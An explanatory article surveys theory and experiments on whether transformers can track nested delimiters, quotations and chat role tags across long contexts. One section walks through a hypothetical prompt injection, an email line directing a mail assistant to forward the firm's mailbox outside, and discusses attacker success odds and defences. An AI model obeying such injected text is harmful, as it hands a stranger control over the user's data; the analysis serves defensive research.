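# Can transformers reliably track delimited scope across very long contexts?

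## What it means to track delimited scope

A delimiter is a token or string that marks where a stretch of text begins or ends, such as a bracket, a quotation mark, an XML tag or a speaker label in a chat log. The scope of a delimiter, or pair of delimiters, is the text it governs. Tracking scope means knowing at every point in a text which scopes are still open. People do this easily when they read a contract that quotes an older one. They understand that a promise inside the quotation may no longer bind anyone, even though the same promise after the closing quotation mark binds both parties. Large language models need the same ability to process emails, web pages and programs. Nearly all of them are transformers, a neural network design with no component dedicated to tracking scope.

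### How a transformer processes text

A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), a guide from the security firm HiddenLayer, splits "Why is the sky blue?" into six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, and splits "chatbot" into two.

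The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned in training. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, write out the whole computation, and the part that bears on scope is short. The starting vector at position i is

z(i) = e(x(i)) + p(i)

where e(x(i)) is the embedding of the token at that position and p(i) is a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the position. The model needs the second term because the next operation is a sum, and a sum comes out the same in any order.

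That operation is attention. From each position's vector the model computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position i and the key at an earlier position j gives a score. A function by the name of softmax turns the scores into positive weights α that add up to one, and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values:

c(i) = α(i,1)·v(1) + α(i,2)·v(2) + … + α(i,i)·v(i)

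The sum stops at i because a language model has no access to later text. If the weights are equal across n tokens, each token has weight 1/n, so a single bracket in a million tokens shifts the average by about a millionth. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, attention copies that token's value almost unchanged from any distance, but only if its score stays well above all the others put together.

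A small network then transforms each position's vector separately. Attention and this network make up one layer, the model stacks a fixed number of layers, and the vector that leaves the last one yields a probability for every possible next token. An ordinary parser takes a million steps to get through a million tokens and updates its record of open brackets at each. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, in the same number of layers for a hundred tokens as for a million, and inputs now do run into the millions, as Yang and colleagues note. (A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers gets extra steps, one pass through the layers for each token it writes.)

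### Depth, nesting and the Dyck languages

Nesting depth is the number of scopes open at a given position. For brackets it is a matter of counting:

depth(i) = openings up to position i − closings up to position i

For the string ( [ ] [ ] ) the count runs as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ( | ) | ] | [ | ] | ) |
| Openings so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
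| Closings so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under this convention, a closing bracket's depth is one lower than its opener's, as positions 3 and 4 show. With a single type of bracket, a string is correctly nested exactly when the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero.

When there are several types of bracket, counting depth is not enough. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, give the example of "[()]", which is valid, and "([)]", which is not, though both have the depths 1, 2, 1, 0. To tell them apart, a program needs a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the list, and when a closing bracket arrives, it removes the latest one and checks that the two are of the same type. Depth is the length of that list. For a model that processes correspondence,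 the contents of the list matter more than its length, since knowing that two quotations are open does not tell it whose words they are.

Theorists call the set of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket Dyck-k. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) define it recursively. A string belongs to the set if it is empty, or if it consists of an opening bracket, a string from the set, the matching closing bracket and another string from the set. Dyck-k matters beyond brackets because, by a classical theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, every context-free language can be derived from some Dyck-k by two simple operations. Context-free languages cover most of the grammar of programming languages. A device that cannot handle nested brackets will therefore struggle with many other context-free languages.

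Bounded-depth Dyck contains only the Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds a fixed number D. If a opens a bracket and b closes it, D = 1 allows strings such as ab and abab, and D = 2 also allows aabb and aababb. There are k^d possible stacks at depth d, so two bracket types and a limit of three give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks. A machine with a small fixed memory can therefore track the current stack through a text of any length. No fixed memory is enough without a depth limit, because the number of possible stacks is then unbounded.

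Yao and colleagues defend the limit on nesting depth as realistic by citing linguistic work in which clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep, and Wen and colleagues defend it on the same ground. This evidence fits sentences people write in good faith, but it is less reassuring for machine-readable documents, where nesting can go much deeper. An attacker who writes a malicious document can also choose its depth.

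Straight quotation marks are also harder to track because, unlike brackets, they look the same whether they open or close. Whether a word is inside a quotation therefore depends on whether the number of marks before it is odd or even. This is the parity problem. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) could not get small transformers to fit even the training data for this problem. Ordinary prose offers other clues, such as the space before an opening mark, and a model can rely on them as long as they are present.

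### Flat and nested scope in a prompt

A chat model receives a conversation as one long token sequence. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation, a chat template, which is a fixed format specific to each model, joins the messages and puts role tags between them. These tags are delimiters that mark whose text follows. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older guide, adds that language models have no built-in handling of roles, so the tags have to indicate who is speaking. The form of the tags is a convention and can differ even between chat models built from the same base model. Of two built from Mistral-7B, one encloses each user message between an opening and a closing marker, while the other puts a speaker label at the start of every turn. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents the same variety across model families.

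Suppose a shipping firm uses an assistant to handle mail. The assistant's prompt begins with a marker that opens the system part, where the firm's developer has written "You help our staff with their mail." Another marker opens the user part, which contains an employee's request: "Summarise the newest message from the port." The model calls a mail program, and another marker opens the tool part, which contains the program's output as a record in JSON, a data format that relies on braces and quotation marks. One field contains an email from a port agent. The agent quotes a customs clerk's earlier email, "Send the cargo list by Friday," and writes below the quotation, "I have already done this."

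The role tags in this prompt form a flat scope, where no part contains another, so the latest role tag before a token determines which part the token belongs to. This rule holds even if the mail program returns a long thread and the tag is two hundred thousand tokens back.

The rule of going by the latest opening delimiter fails inside the tool part, because the material there is nested. If the tool part counts as depth one, the record is at depth two, the agent's email at three and the clerk's at four. When the clerk's quotation closes, the depth returns to three, the level of the agent's email. But the latest opening delimiter before "I have already done this" is still the clerk's, so a model following the rule would report that the clerk had sent the list. The model needs to find the latest opener that has not been closed, which means matching up all the delimiters in between. Even a single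 level of nesting makes a formal difference. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) shows that a simple logic of "earlier" and "immediately before" can define the bracket strings of depth one but not those of depth two.

Developers want models to track scope correctly because scope determines which text has authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions come from several parties and can conflict. OpenAI resolves these conflicts by rank. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, system messages outrank developer messages, developer messages outrank user messages, and tool output has no authority. This ranking is flat, but the document also has a rule that involves nesting, which removes authority from anything in quotation marks, JSON or XML inside any message, including a user's own. Unquoted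 text can still give authority to quoted text. In one example, a developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to adopt the style they ask for but ignore anything in them that would affect substance. The model must identify where the quotation begins and ends, and apply the developer's instruction to the text inside it.

The structure inside the tool output does not always matter for safety. If nothing in that output has authority, a model that mistakes the agent for the clerk will get the summary wrong, but the mistake gives no one authority. The risk is greater when one message mixes trusted and untrusted text, as when an employee pastes an email in quotation marks and then adds a request. The model may ignore the request if it misses the closing quotation mark, or follow instructions in the email if it treats the quotation as ending too early.

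### Prompt injection

An attacker can try to cause exactly that error. Suppose the port agent's email contained a line telling the assistant to forward the firm's mailbox to an outside address. An assistant that complied would be treating a stranger's words as if the employee had written them. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, a model obeys text from an untrusted source as though it were an instruction from a trusted one. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) distinguish attacks that come through a tool's output, like this one, from those in which users disguise their own messages as system text or earlier replies by the model.

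A model could refuse to forward the mailbox without having tracked the scope of the email. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist because it identifies the text as outside data or because the request resembles attacks it met in training, and that only the first protects against an attack with unfamiliar wording. Compliance is just as ambiguous, because the model may have lost track of where the text came from or may have represented the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway.

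### Four questions about reliability

Whether transformers can track scope reliably therefore depends on four questions. Does any setting of a transformer's parameters represent scope correctly? Does training find such a setting? Does the solution stay correct on texts longer than those in training? Does the model act on what it represents when someone is trying to deceive it?

Bounded-depth brackets show that transformers can learn a task at the lengths they train on and still fail at longer ones. Every theory of transformers that Altabaa and colleagues could apply to these strings classes them as easy, so a solution exists. Four-layer models trained on input sizes up to 256 learned strings of depth up to four, with one or two types of bracket, at every size in that range. When the researchers trained only on sizes up to 32, the models fell below the passing mark before size 256, despite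 trials of three model sizes and nine kinds of positional encoding. Tasks with very similar structure can also differ in how well transformers generalize to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa with strings made of ab and aabb. Transformers generalized to longer strings far better on one pattern than on the other, and no earlier theory explained why.

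None of these experiments included an attacker, and security against one requires a stricter standard of success. Altabaa and colleagues count a bracket task as solved when the best of five training runs gets at least 90% of whole strings right. That is a sensible bar for testing what an architecture can learn, but it would be worthless as a security guarantee, and even a far better average would not help much. If a model misjudges scope on one input in a thousand, a user who sends it ordinary documents will seldom notice. But an attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000), and with five thousand attempts the chance passes 99%. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and searches for inputs that defeat it, does better than one who guesses blindly, because a low average error rate on ordinary inputs does not limit the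 error rate on inputs chosen to cause errors. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

Engineers have two candidate remedies. The common one is better delimiters, such as XML tags around untrusted text or role tags that use reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that ordinary text is not supposed to produce. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted data in a dedicated block or a structured format, and warns that its models can otherwise find it extremely hard to tell such data from the developer's own instructions. But a delimiter appears only at the edge of its scope, so the model has to carry the information from there to every token inside, however distant. The other remedy is to label each token with its source. The software that runs the model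 knows which channel each token came through, and it can add a provenance embedding to the starting vector z(i), so the model does not have to search for the latest role tag. The label does not distinguish the clerk's words from the agent's inside one email unless the software parses the email first, and the model still has to learn to use the label.

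## What theorems say about transformers and brackets

Theorists study whether any setting of a transformer's parameters represents scope correctly. Some choose parameters by hand and prove that the resulting model answers correctly on every input, while others prove that no parameters can achieve this. Both work with simplified transformers, and many of the results depend on the simplifications. A common one is hard attention, in which a head (one attention operation; a layer can run several side by side) puts all its attention weight on the highest-scoring token. Real models use soft attention, a softmax average in which every token keeps some weight. The theorems also differ in masking (whether a position can draw on later tokens or only on earlier ones), width (how many numbers represent each token) and precision (how many bits each number has).

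### Fetching the latest marker

Flat scope needs only one attention head. Suppose each token's embedding includes a number m(j) that equals 1 for a role tag and 0 for anything else, and give the token at position j of an n-token input the score

s(j) = 2·m(j) + j/n

Every role tag scores above 2 and every other token scores at most 1, so the top-scoring token is always a tag. Because the term j/n increases along the text, the latest tag scores highest. With hard attention, each position then copies the value of the tag that governs it, from any distance. Yang and colleagues state that tie-breaking terms like j/n must be too small to lift a token above one that scored higher without them. Some theorists define hard attention to select the rightmost of the top-scoring tokens, so the head needs no positional encoding.

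Soft attention has difficulty singling out the most recent tag in a long prompt. Yang and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work which shows that if the top score exceeds every other by at least γ, the soft weights differ from the hard ones by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total. In a prompt of a million tokens, two role tags a thousand tokens apart differ in score by only 0.001, so the head would blend their roles almost equally. The model can sharpen the choice by multiplying all scores by a constant, but bringing the error bound below 1% requires a constant of about 19,000 here, and about 19 million if two tags can be adjacent. Yao and colleagues need a similar factor, on the order of n·log(nD), to convert one of their hard-attention networks for depth D into a soft one.

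Distance alone is much easier to handle. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the input ends with a position number, one layer can return the token at that position, for inputs up to length N, with width and precision that grow only with log N. Each position gets its own vector, nearly at right angles to the others, so the key at the requested position scores at least 3η/4 and every other key at most η/4, where η is a multiplier on the scores. The requested token receives at least three quarters of the weight once η reaches 2·ln(3N), which is about 30 for a million tokens. Attention can therefore retrieve a token from a known position with little width or precision. But the position of the latest role tag is not given, and only its position distinguishes it from older tags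 of the same kind.

Both results require enough precision to tell positions apart. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, but a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a model that uses 16-bit numbers must represent each position with more than one of them.

### Two rounds for depth two

To track nested scope, a model has to pair up delimiters. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a construction, based on work by Yao and colleagues, for one type of bracket nested at most two deep. It cancels matching pairs from the inside outwards. In the string (()()), for example, it cancels the two inner pairs first, then the outer pair.

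In the first round, one head at each position fetches the bracket to its left and another fetches the bracket to its right. Wherever an opener comes directly before a closer, the network marks both as matched. This matches position 2 with 3 and position 4 with 5, leaving only the outer pair at positions 1 and 6 unmatched.

The second round repeats the step but skips brackets that are already matched. To find the nearest unmatched bracket to its left, each position gives every earlier position j a score of j/n, minus 1 if the bracket at j already has a partner. The scores for the closer at position 6 are as follows.

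| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) |
| Matched in round one | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Score | 0.17 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.17 |

The head selects position 1, which holds an opener, and this matches the closer at position 6. A mirror-image head finds the closer for position 1. A last step checks that no bracket remains unmatched and accepts the string. On ((())), two rounds would leave the outermost pair unmatched, and the network would correctly reject the string as too deep.

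The construction assumes hard attention, the positional encoding j/n, and heads that can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Because of the last assumption, it describes a checker for finished documents rather than a chat model, which has no access to later text. It would also handle ordinary words between the brackets if they started out marked as matched and both rounds used the skipping score.

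### How size grows with depth

Yao and colleagues proved that, for any number of bracket types k and any depth limit D, a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers recognises the bounded-depth Dyck strings. The number of values each layer needs per token grows only with log k, and the precision it needs grows with log n, where n is the length of the string. Extra bracket types add little because a matching step only has to compare two type labels and set an error flag if they differ, but each extra level of nesting takes another layer. By this method, a model with 50 layers could handle 49 levels of nesting in a text of any length, provided that its precision grew with log n.

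Their other construction has two layers whatever the depth limit, and it draws only on earlier tokens, as a chat model does. In the first layer, each position averages over the text so far, with +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer. The result is the depth divided by the position, d/i. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed size, removes the division by i. The network then stores the depth as a direction in the plane,

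(cos θ, sin θ), where tan θ = d / (D + 2 − d)

The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ. In the second layer, each position gives an earlier token j the score

20D² · (dot product of the two depth vectors) + 2 · (1 if j is an opener, otherwise 0) + j/n

The head selects the latest opener at the current depth, which is also the latest opener still unclosed. Once the clerk's quotation has closed, the head therefore selects the opener of the port agent's email, as the mail assistant needs.

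Here, as D grows from 4 to 100, the guaranteed gap between the products for equal and unequal depths shrinks from 1/160 to 1/100,000, and the multiplier 20D² rises from 320 to 200,000 to compensate. Although the theorem is about a soft-attention network, its second layer relies on a head that behaves as hard attention, so the network must also sharpen that head's attention.

Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof by Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) that hard-attention transformers with masking recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages that a machine with finite memory can recognise without counting in cycles, such as alternating between odd and even. Bounded-depth Dyck strings are star-free for any fixed k and D, but straight quotation marks pose the parity problem and are not, because a quotation is open only when the number of marks so far is odd.

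Yao and colleagues also prove that no hard-attention network recognises Dyck strings, even of depth two, unless its precision grows with log n. This is compatible with the star-free theorem because the two proofs treat ties differently. Yao and colleagues rank tokens by their vectors alone, while the star-free theorem lets position decide between equal scores, so the model gets the order of the tokens without having to store it in a positional encoding.

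### Counting brackets, and the string ([)]

A model can also track brackets without fetching any particular token. C-RASP is a small programming language for this kind of computation, in which programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition (prefix counting). Every C-RASP program compiles into a causal transformer (one that draws only on earlier tokens) whose heads spread soft attention equally over the text.

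With one type of bracket, running totals of openers and closers are enough to check whether a string is balanced. With several types, keeping separate totals for each would wrongly accept the string ([)], where each type balances on its own but the pairs cross.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ) | ] |
| Round brackets open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square brackets open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
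| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neither total falls below zero and both end at zero, so a program with separate counts accepts the string. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) treats the strings that pass this weaker test as a separate language called Shuffle-Dyck. A model that relied on separate counts could determine that a sentence is inside both an email and a quotation, but not which contains the other.

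Altabaa and colleagues repair the method by counting each type separately at each depth. For type t and depth d, their program counts the openers of type t that raise the depth to d and the closers of type t that lower it from d. It registers an error as soon as closers outnumber openers for any type and depth. In ([)], a square bracket opens depth two and a round bracket closes it, so at position 3 the program has counted one round closer at depth two and no round opener, and it rejects the string. The method works because openers and closers at each depth must alternate, so each closer pairs with the opener just before it at that depth.

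The program needs 2kD counts for the combinations of type and depth, plus three for all openers, all closers and all errors. With ten kinds of tag and a depth limit of 20, that makes 403 counts, while there are more than 10^20 possible stacks. The counts are enough to reconstruct the stack, because at each depth that is still open, exactly one type has one more opener than closers. A model could therefore use them both to check the string and to work out whose words it is processing.

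The weakness is again small margins. Equal attention represents each count as an average over the text so far, so a single bracket changes it less as the text grows, an effect called context dilution. The effect compounds when one average feeds another. In the two-layer recogniser that Yang and colleagues describe for a single bracket type, the first layer computes the balance of brackets and the second averages the errors. One misplaced bracket in a text of n tokens can leave a final signal as small as 1/n², which is one part in a trillion for a million tokens.

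### Why one layer is not enough

All the constructions for nested brackets so far use at least two layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recognise bounded-depth Dyck strings only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the input. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory one token at a time, can recognise them at constant size.

Their argument turns the transformer into a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob, who divide the tokens between them in any way they like. Attention in a single layer is a weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights. Alice and Bob can each work out the part that comes from their own tokens and exchange the results. This takes at most

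3m(p + log N)H bits

for a transformer of width m with H heads and p-bit numbers on an input of N tokens. If a task demands more communication than that, the transformer cannot perform it.

Suppose a string with two types of bracket consists of adjacent pairs, such as [](), and Alice holds all the openers while Bob holds all the closers. The string is correct only if their two lists of types match, and a protocol that is certain to catch every mismatch needs at least one bit of communication per pair. So even depth one is too much for a small single-layer transformer.

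At practical sizes, the bound is too loose to rule out any model in use. A million tokens make 500,000 pairs, and with 16-bit numbers the bound excludes only layers whose width multiplied by their number of heads is below about 4,600. Large language models are well above that. They also have dozens of layers, and the causal construction of Yao and colleagues needs only two. The theorem does explain why a single round of averaging is poorly suited to bracket matching.

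### Nesting without a depth limit

The best-known negative results come from Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020). As Yao and colleagues recount, Hahn proved that no hard-attention transformer recognises Dyck-k with unlimited nesting depth, even with a single type of bracket and positional encodings of unlimited precision. The idea of the proof, which Yao and colleagues borrowed for their own precision theorem, is to fix a small share of the input so that every head's top-scoring token is always among the fixed ones. The transformer's verdict then depends only on the fixed tokens, so an error can be placed in the rest of the string without changing it.

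Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker, and limits how much influence a single token can have. If all attention scores lie between −B and B however long the text is, no token can receive more than e^(2B)/n of the weight, where n is the number of tokens. With B = 5, that is about 2% in a text of a million tokens and 0.02% in a text of a hundred million. If the rest of the network also has a bounded Lipschitz constant, meaning that a small change in its input produces at most a proportionally small change in its output, then replacing one bracket changes the final probabilities by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the text grows. But one bracket can make a legal continuation illegal, so in a long enough text the model cannot give the right probabilities in both cases. This limits the model's confidence, but a model that gives the right answer only slightly more probability than the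 wrong one still passes a test that checks only which is more probable.

Later constructions avoid Hahn's limits by breaking his assumptions. In the position lookup of Bhattamishra and colleagues, scores grow with the length of the text, n. Layer normalization can also magnify a small difference by a factor of order n, and Yao and colleagues used this to extend their two-layer network to Dyck-k with no depth limit. The extended network needs n as part of its input, and Yao and colleagues warn that training may not find this solution.

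Hayakawa and Sato's network uses no positional encoding. It has five causal layers, a width that grows with log k, and a special token at the start of the text. The first layer takes an equal-weight average over the text so far and works out each position from the start token's share, which falls as the text gets longer. The next two layers compute the depth and the depth plus one, because a closing bracket's depth is one lower than its opener's. The fourth layer matches each closer with the nearest opener at the right depth, and the fifth checks that all the matches succeeded and that the final depth is zero.

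General theories of transformers disagree about unlimited nesting. Altabaa and colleagues collected their predictions, four of which appear below.

| Theory | What it models | Limited depth | One type, unlimited depth | Two types, unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention with masking | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| C-RASP | Prefix counting | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| TC0 | Soft attention with precision of order log n | Easy | Easy | Easy |
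| BAPO | A limited flow of information from earlier to later text | Easy | Hard | Hard |

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve when their gates can test whether a sum exceeds a threshold. Such circuits can simulate soft-attention transformers, so TC0 is an upper bound on what these transformers can do. "Easy" in the TC0 row means only that the theory does not rule out the task. C-RASP is a lower bound, since transformers can do whatever C-RASP programs can do and may also be able to do tasks that those programs can't.

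Dyck-2 with unlimited depth is such a task. Consider a string of 100 openers, each round or square, followed by 100 closers. There are 2^100 possible first halves, about 10^30, and each requires a different second half. A program with ten counts can distinguish at most 101^10 first halves, about 10^20, so it must treat some of them as identical. Programs with more counts fail in the same way on longer strings. The networks of Yao and colleagues and of Hayakawa and Sato avoid this failure because their attention can retrieve a particular opener by its depth, which equal averaging cannot do.

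BAPO is a model of communication. It cuts the text in two at an arbitrary point and allows the later part to draw on a summary of a bits and on b tokens from the earlier part. Altabaa and colleagues proved that recognising Dyck strings of unlimited depth up to length N requires

a + log₂(b + 1) > log₂ N − 4

For a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 16 bits, so "hard" means only that no fixed budget is enough for every length. BAPO also has no proven connection to transformers.

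Whether a transformer can recognise brackets nested to unlimited depth depends on its numerical precision. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof by London and Kanade (2025) that soft-attention transformers with fixed precision stay within AC0, a weaker class of circuits that has no threshold gates and cannot recognise Dyck strings of unlimited depth. Constructions that recognise these strings must therefore use more bits per number as the text grows, but the software that runs language models uses number formats of fixed size. Strictly, then, no deployed model can recognise Dyck-k at every length. But every deployed model also has a maximum input length, and the theorem does not rule out recognition up to that length. In practice, success depends on whether the numerical differences that determine the answer are still larger than the rounding error when the text is that long.

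### Models that restrict attention to a window

The compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length, so some models use local attention, where each position attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* proves that the output of a model with only local attention depends only on a fixed number of tokens at the end of the input. Each layer extends this reach by one window. With 48 layers and windows of 4,096 tokens, the reach is 196,608 tokens, so a role tag 200,000 tokens back has no effect on the output.

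Models can avoid this by mixing local and global attention. The same paper shows that, with fixed precision and no positional encoding, global attention alone can test whether something occurred earlier but cannot recognise the strings that end in a given token, because it cannot isolate the most recent position. Local attention can isolate that position, and a mixture of the two recognises languages that neither can recognise alone.

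The mixture still fails on brackets of depth two, for a reason that also matters for role tags. Under the paper's criterion, the mixture cannot recognise a language if the smallest finite-state machine for that language has two states, A and B, where one string leads from A to B, another leads from B to A, and a third leads from each state back to itself. For brackets of depth two, these states are "nothing open" and "one bracket open". An opener leads from the first to the second, a closer leads back, and a complete pair returns the machine to whichever of the two states it started in.

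Flat scope has the same pattern. In a machine that records whether the latest role tag was a user tag or a tool tag, a tool tag switches the state one way, a user tag switches it back, and an ordinary word leaves it unchanged. So by the paper's criterion, a fixed-precision transformer without positional encoding cannot track the latest role tag through text of unlimited length, even with both kinds of attention. Depth-one brackets are recognisable only because each opener is right next to its closer, and ordinary words between them would produce the same pattern. This agrees with the single-head method for flat scope, which encodes recency in the term j/n and needs more precision as the text grows. A fixed-precision model can still track the latest tag up to some maximum length.

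In theory, a local attention window of one token is more powerful than a wider one, because a wider window can detect that something occurred in the last few tokens but not where. Positional information that repeats in a cycle at least as long as the window removes this disadvantage. In the paper's experiments on formal languages, a window of one consistently performed best, and neither of two popular positional encodings made up for a lack of local attention. These results support adding very short windows to global attention. They don't support replacing global attention with windows of several thousand tokens, which save computation but lose distant tags.

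### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist but not that training produces them, and Yao and colleagues tested whether it does in their own case. They trained small transformers on strings with eight types of bracket, depth up to ten and lengths up to 700, and tested them on lengths from 701 to 1,400. At the training lengths, models with two or more layers were nearly perfect with each of three positional encodings. On the longer strings, they stayed nearly perfect only with the encoding from the proofs, a single number proportional to the position. The two standard encodings, one learned and one built from sine waves, failed because the models had not been trained on encodings of positions beyond 700.

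These tests scored the share of closing brackets whose type the model predicted with confidence, which is a lenient measure for long texts. At 99.9% per bracket, and with independent errors, a model gets a string with 500 closing brackets entirely right only 61% of the time. The proportional encoding, which succeeded in these tests, did worse than learned encodings on ordinary language. When Yao and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text, validation loss (prediction error on text held back from training) was 1.55 with the proportional encoding and 1.31 with learned encodings.

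## Small transformers trained on brackets and state tracking

Yao and colleagues scored their trained models one closing bracket at a time. Altabaa and colleagues set a harder test by requiring a model to get a whole string right. Brackets are one of seven task families in their suite. The others are simple functions of a bit string (such as parity), looking up an item by its position, functions of a few hidden positions, binary addition, chained lookups and questions about graphs. Each task has a size n, which for brackets is the number of pairs, and the researchers ask whether a model of fixed size keeps succeeding as n grows.

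### Three tests and one passing mark

In the same-size test, a four-layer transformer is trained on examples of a single size, between 8 and 256, and tested on new examples of that size. The researchers try five amounts of training data, from 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random starts for each. If any of the 25 runs reaches 90%, the task counts as solved at that size.

The longer-input test measures length generalization, the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. Models train on 8,192 examples of sizes 8 to 32 and are tested on sizes up to 256. Three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five random starts make 135 runs per task. A single run has to pass at every tested size.

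In the third test, the researchers gave existing language models a description of each task and three solved examples. They switched reasoning off and tested sizes up to 128.

For most tasks the 90% mark applies to a score that corrects for guessing. If a model's accuracy is a and the best constant answer would score b, the corrected score is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

In the bracket task, the model has to name every token that could legally come next after each token in a string. After ( [ it should name both openers and the closer ], but not ). If the depth limit is two, it should name only ]. The score is the share of strings on which the model makes no errors. Asking instead whether a finished string is correct would require incorrect strings, and it is hard to design ones that a model can't spot by some shortcut.

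A string of 256 pairs has 513 scored positions, so if errors are independent, a model needs about 99.98% accuracy per position to pass. But because only the best run counts, a task can count as passed even if nearly every training run fails to find a solution.

### The bracket results

| Bracket task | Same-size test, up to 256 pairs | Longer-input test, up to 256 pairs | Pretrained models, 128 pairs |
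|---|---|---|---|
| One type, depth at most 4 | Solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| One type, unlimited depth | Solved only up to 64 pairs | Solved by one run of 135 | Not solved |
| Two types, depth at most 4 | Solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Two types, unlimited depth | Solved only up to 64 pairs | Not solved | Not solved |

The rows for a single bracket type look contradictory. With limited depth, models learned the task at every size but did not generalize to longer strings. With unlimited depth, models failed at 128 pairs even when trained on strings of that size, yet one model trained on at most 32 pairs succeeded on strings of up to 256 pairs.

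Part of the contradiction comes from differences in how the two tests were designed. The same-size test used one architecture with one positional encoding, while the longer-input test searched through 27 combinations. The successful run had no positional encoding, only a special token at the start of the text, a setup that wasn't included in the same-size test. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the success to this search and connect it to the C-RASP program that counts openers and closers.

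They do not single out a cause for the failure at limited depth, but the way the model counts may explain it. Equal attention gives the model only an average, the depth divided by the position. With one bracket type and no depth limit, an opener is always legal, so the model only has to detect whether the depth is zero. The average is zero exactly when the depth is zero, at any length. With a limit of four, the model must also detect depth four, because no opener is legal there. The average at that depth is 0.2 at position 20 but 0.008 at position 500. A cutoff that works on short strings is therefore wrong on long ones, unless the model has learned to adjust it to the position. Some weights do make this adjustment, since C-RASP has a program for limited depth too, but a model that trains on at most 32 pairs can do well with cutoffs that suit only short strings.

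The failure at unlimited depth in the same-size test probably has to do with how rarely the hard case comes up. A random string of 256 pairs with no depth limit returns to depth zero only about three times on average. With a limit of four, it reaches zero more than forty times, and it reaches four about as often. Long strings of unlimited depth therefore give a model very little practice at the decisions that matter, compared with strings of limited depth. The failing models' scores fit this explanation. At 128 pairs and above, they got 20% to 33% of strings right, and a model that always answered that the depth returns to zero only at the end would get about 25%.

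The successful run generalized to greater depth as well as greater length, since the deepest point of a random string is typically around level 9 at 32 pairs and around level 27 at 256. But 134 other runs with the same training data did not generalize this way, and no run did so with two bracket types, where the model must also track the type of the latest unclosed opening bracket.

The models also failed to learn parity, the problem posed by straight quotation marks, even at eight bits, where only 256 inputs exist. With the largest training set, accuracy on the training examples stayed between 50% and 59%. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is more the training than a lack of suitable weights. A graph task in the suite supports this view. With feedback only on the final answer, small transformers could not learn to tell whether a list of connections contained a given one.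 When the researchers put the question before the list and gave feedback on every connection, the models learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%.

### Which positional encoding works depends on the task

The nine encodings in the longer-input test differ in how they supply position, and in whether they supply it at all.

| Encoding | How the model receives position |
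|---|---|
| NoPE | No encoding; order matters only because each token draws on earlier ones |
| NoPE with a start token | The same, plus a learned token at the beginning |
| Sinusoidal | Fixed wave patterns added to each token's vector |
| RoPE | Queries and keys rotated by an angle that depends on position |
| YaRN | RoPE, rescaled when the input is longer than in training |
| T5 bias | A learned adjustment to each score, by range of distance |
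| Shaw | A learned vector for each distance up to 16 |
| DeBERTa | Learned terms that combine distance with content |
| ALiBi | A fixed penalty that grows with distance |

None of the positional encodings worked on every task. Only NoPE (no positional encoding) succeeded on brackets of unlimited depth. Sinusoidal encodings generalized to longer inputs when the model had to look up an item by its position, and encodings based on the distance between tokens did so in one-hop induction.

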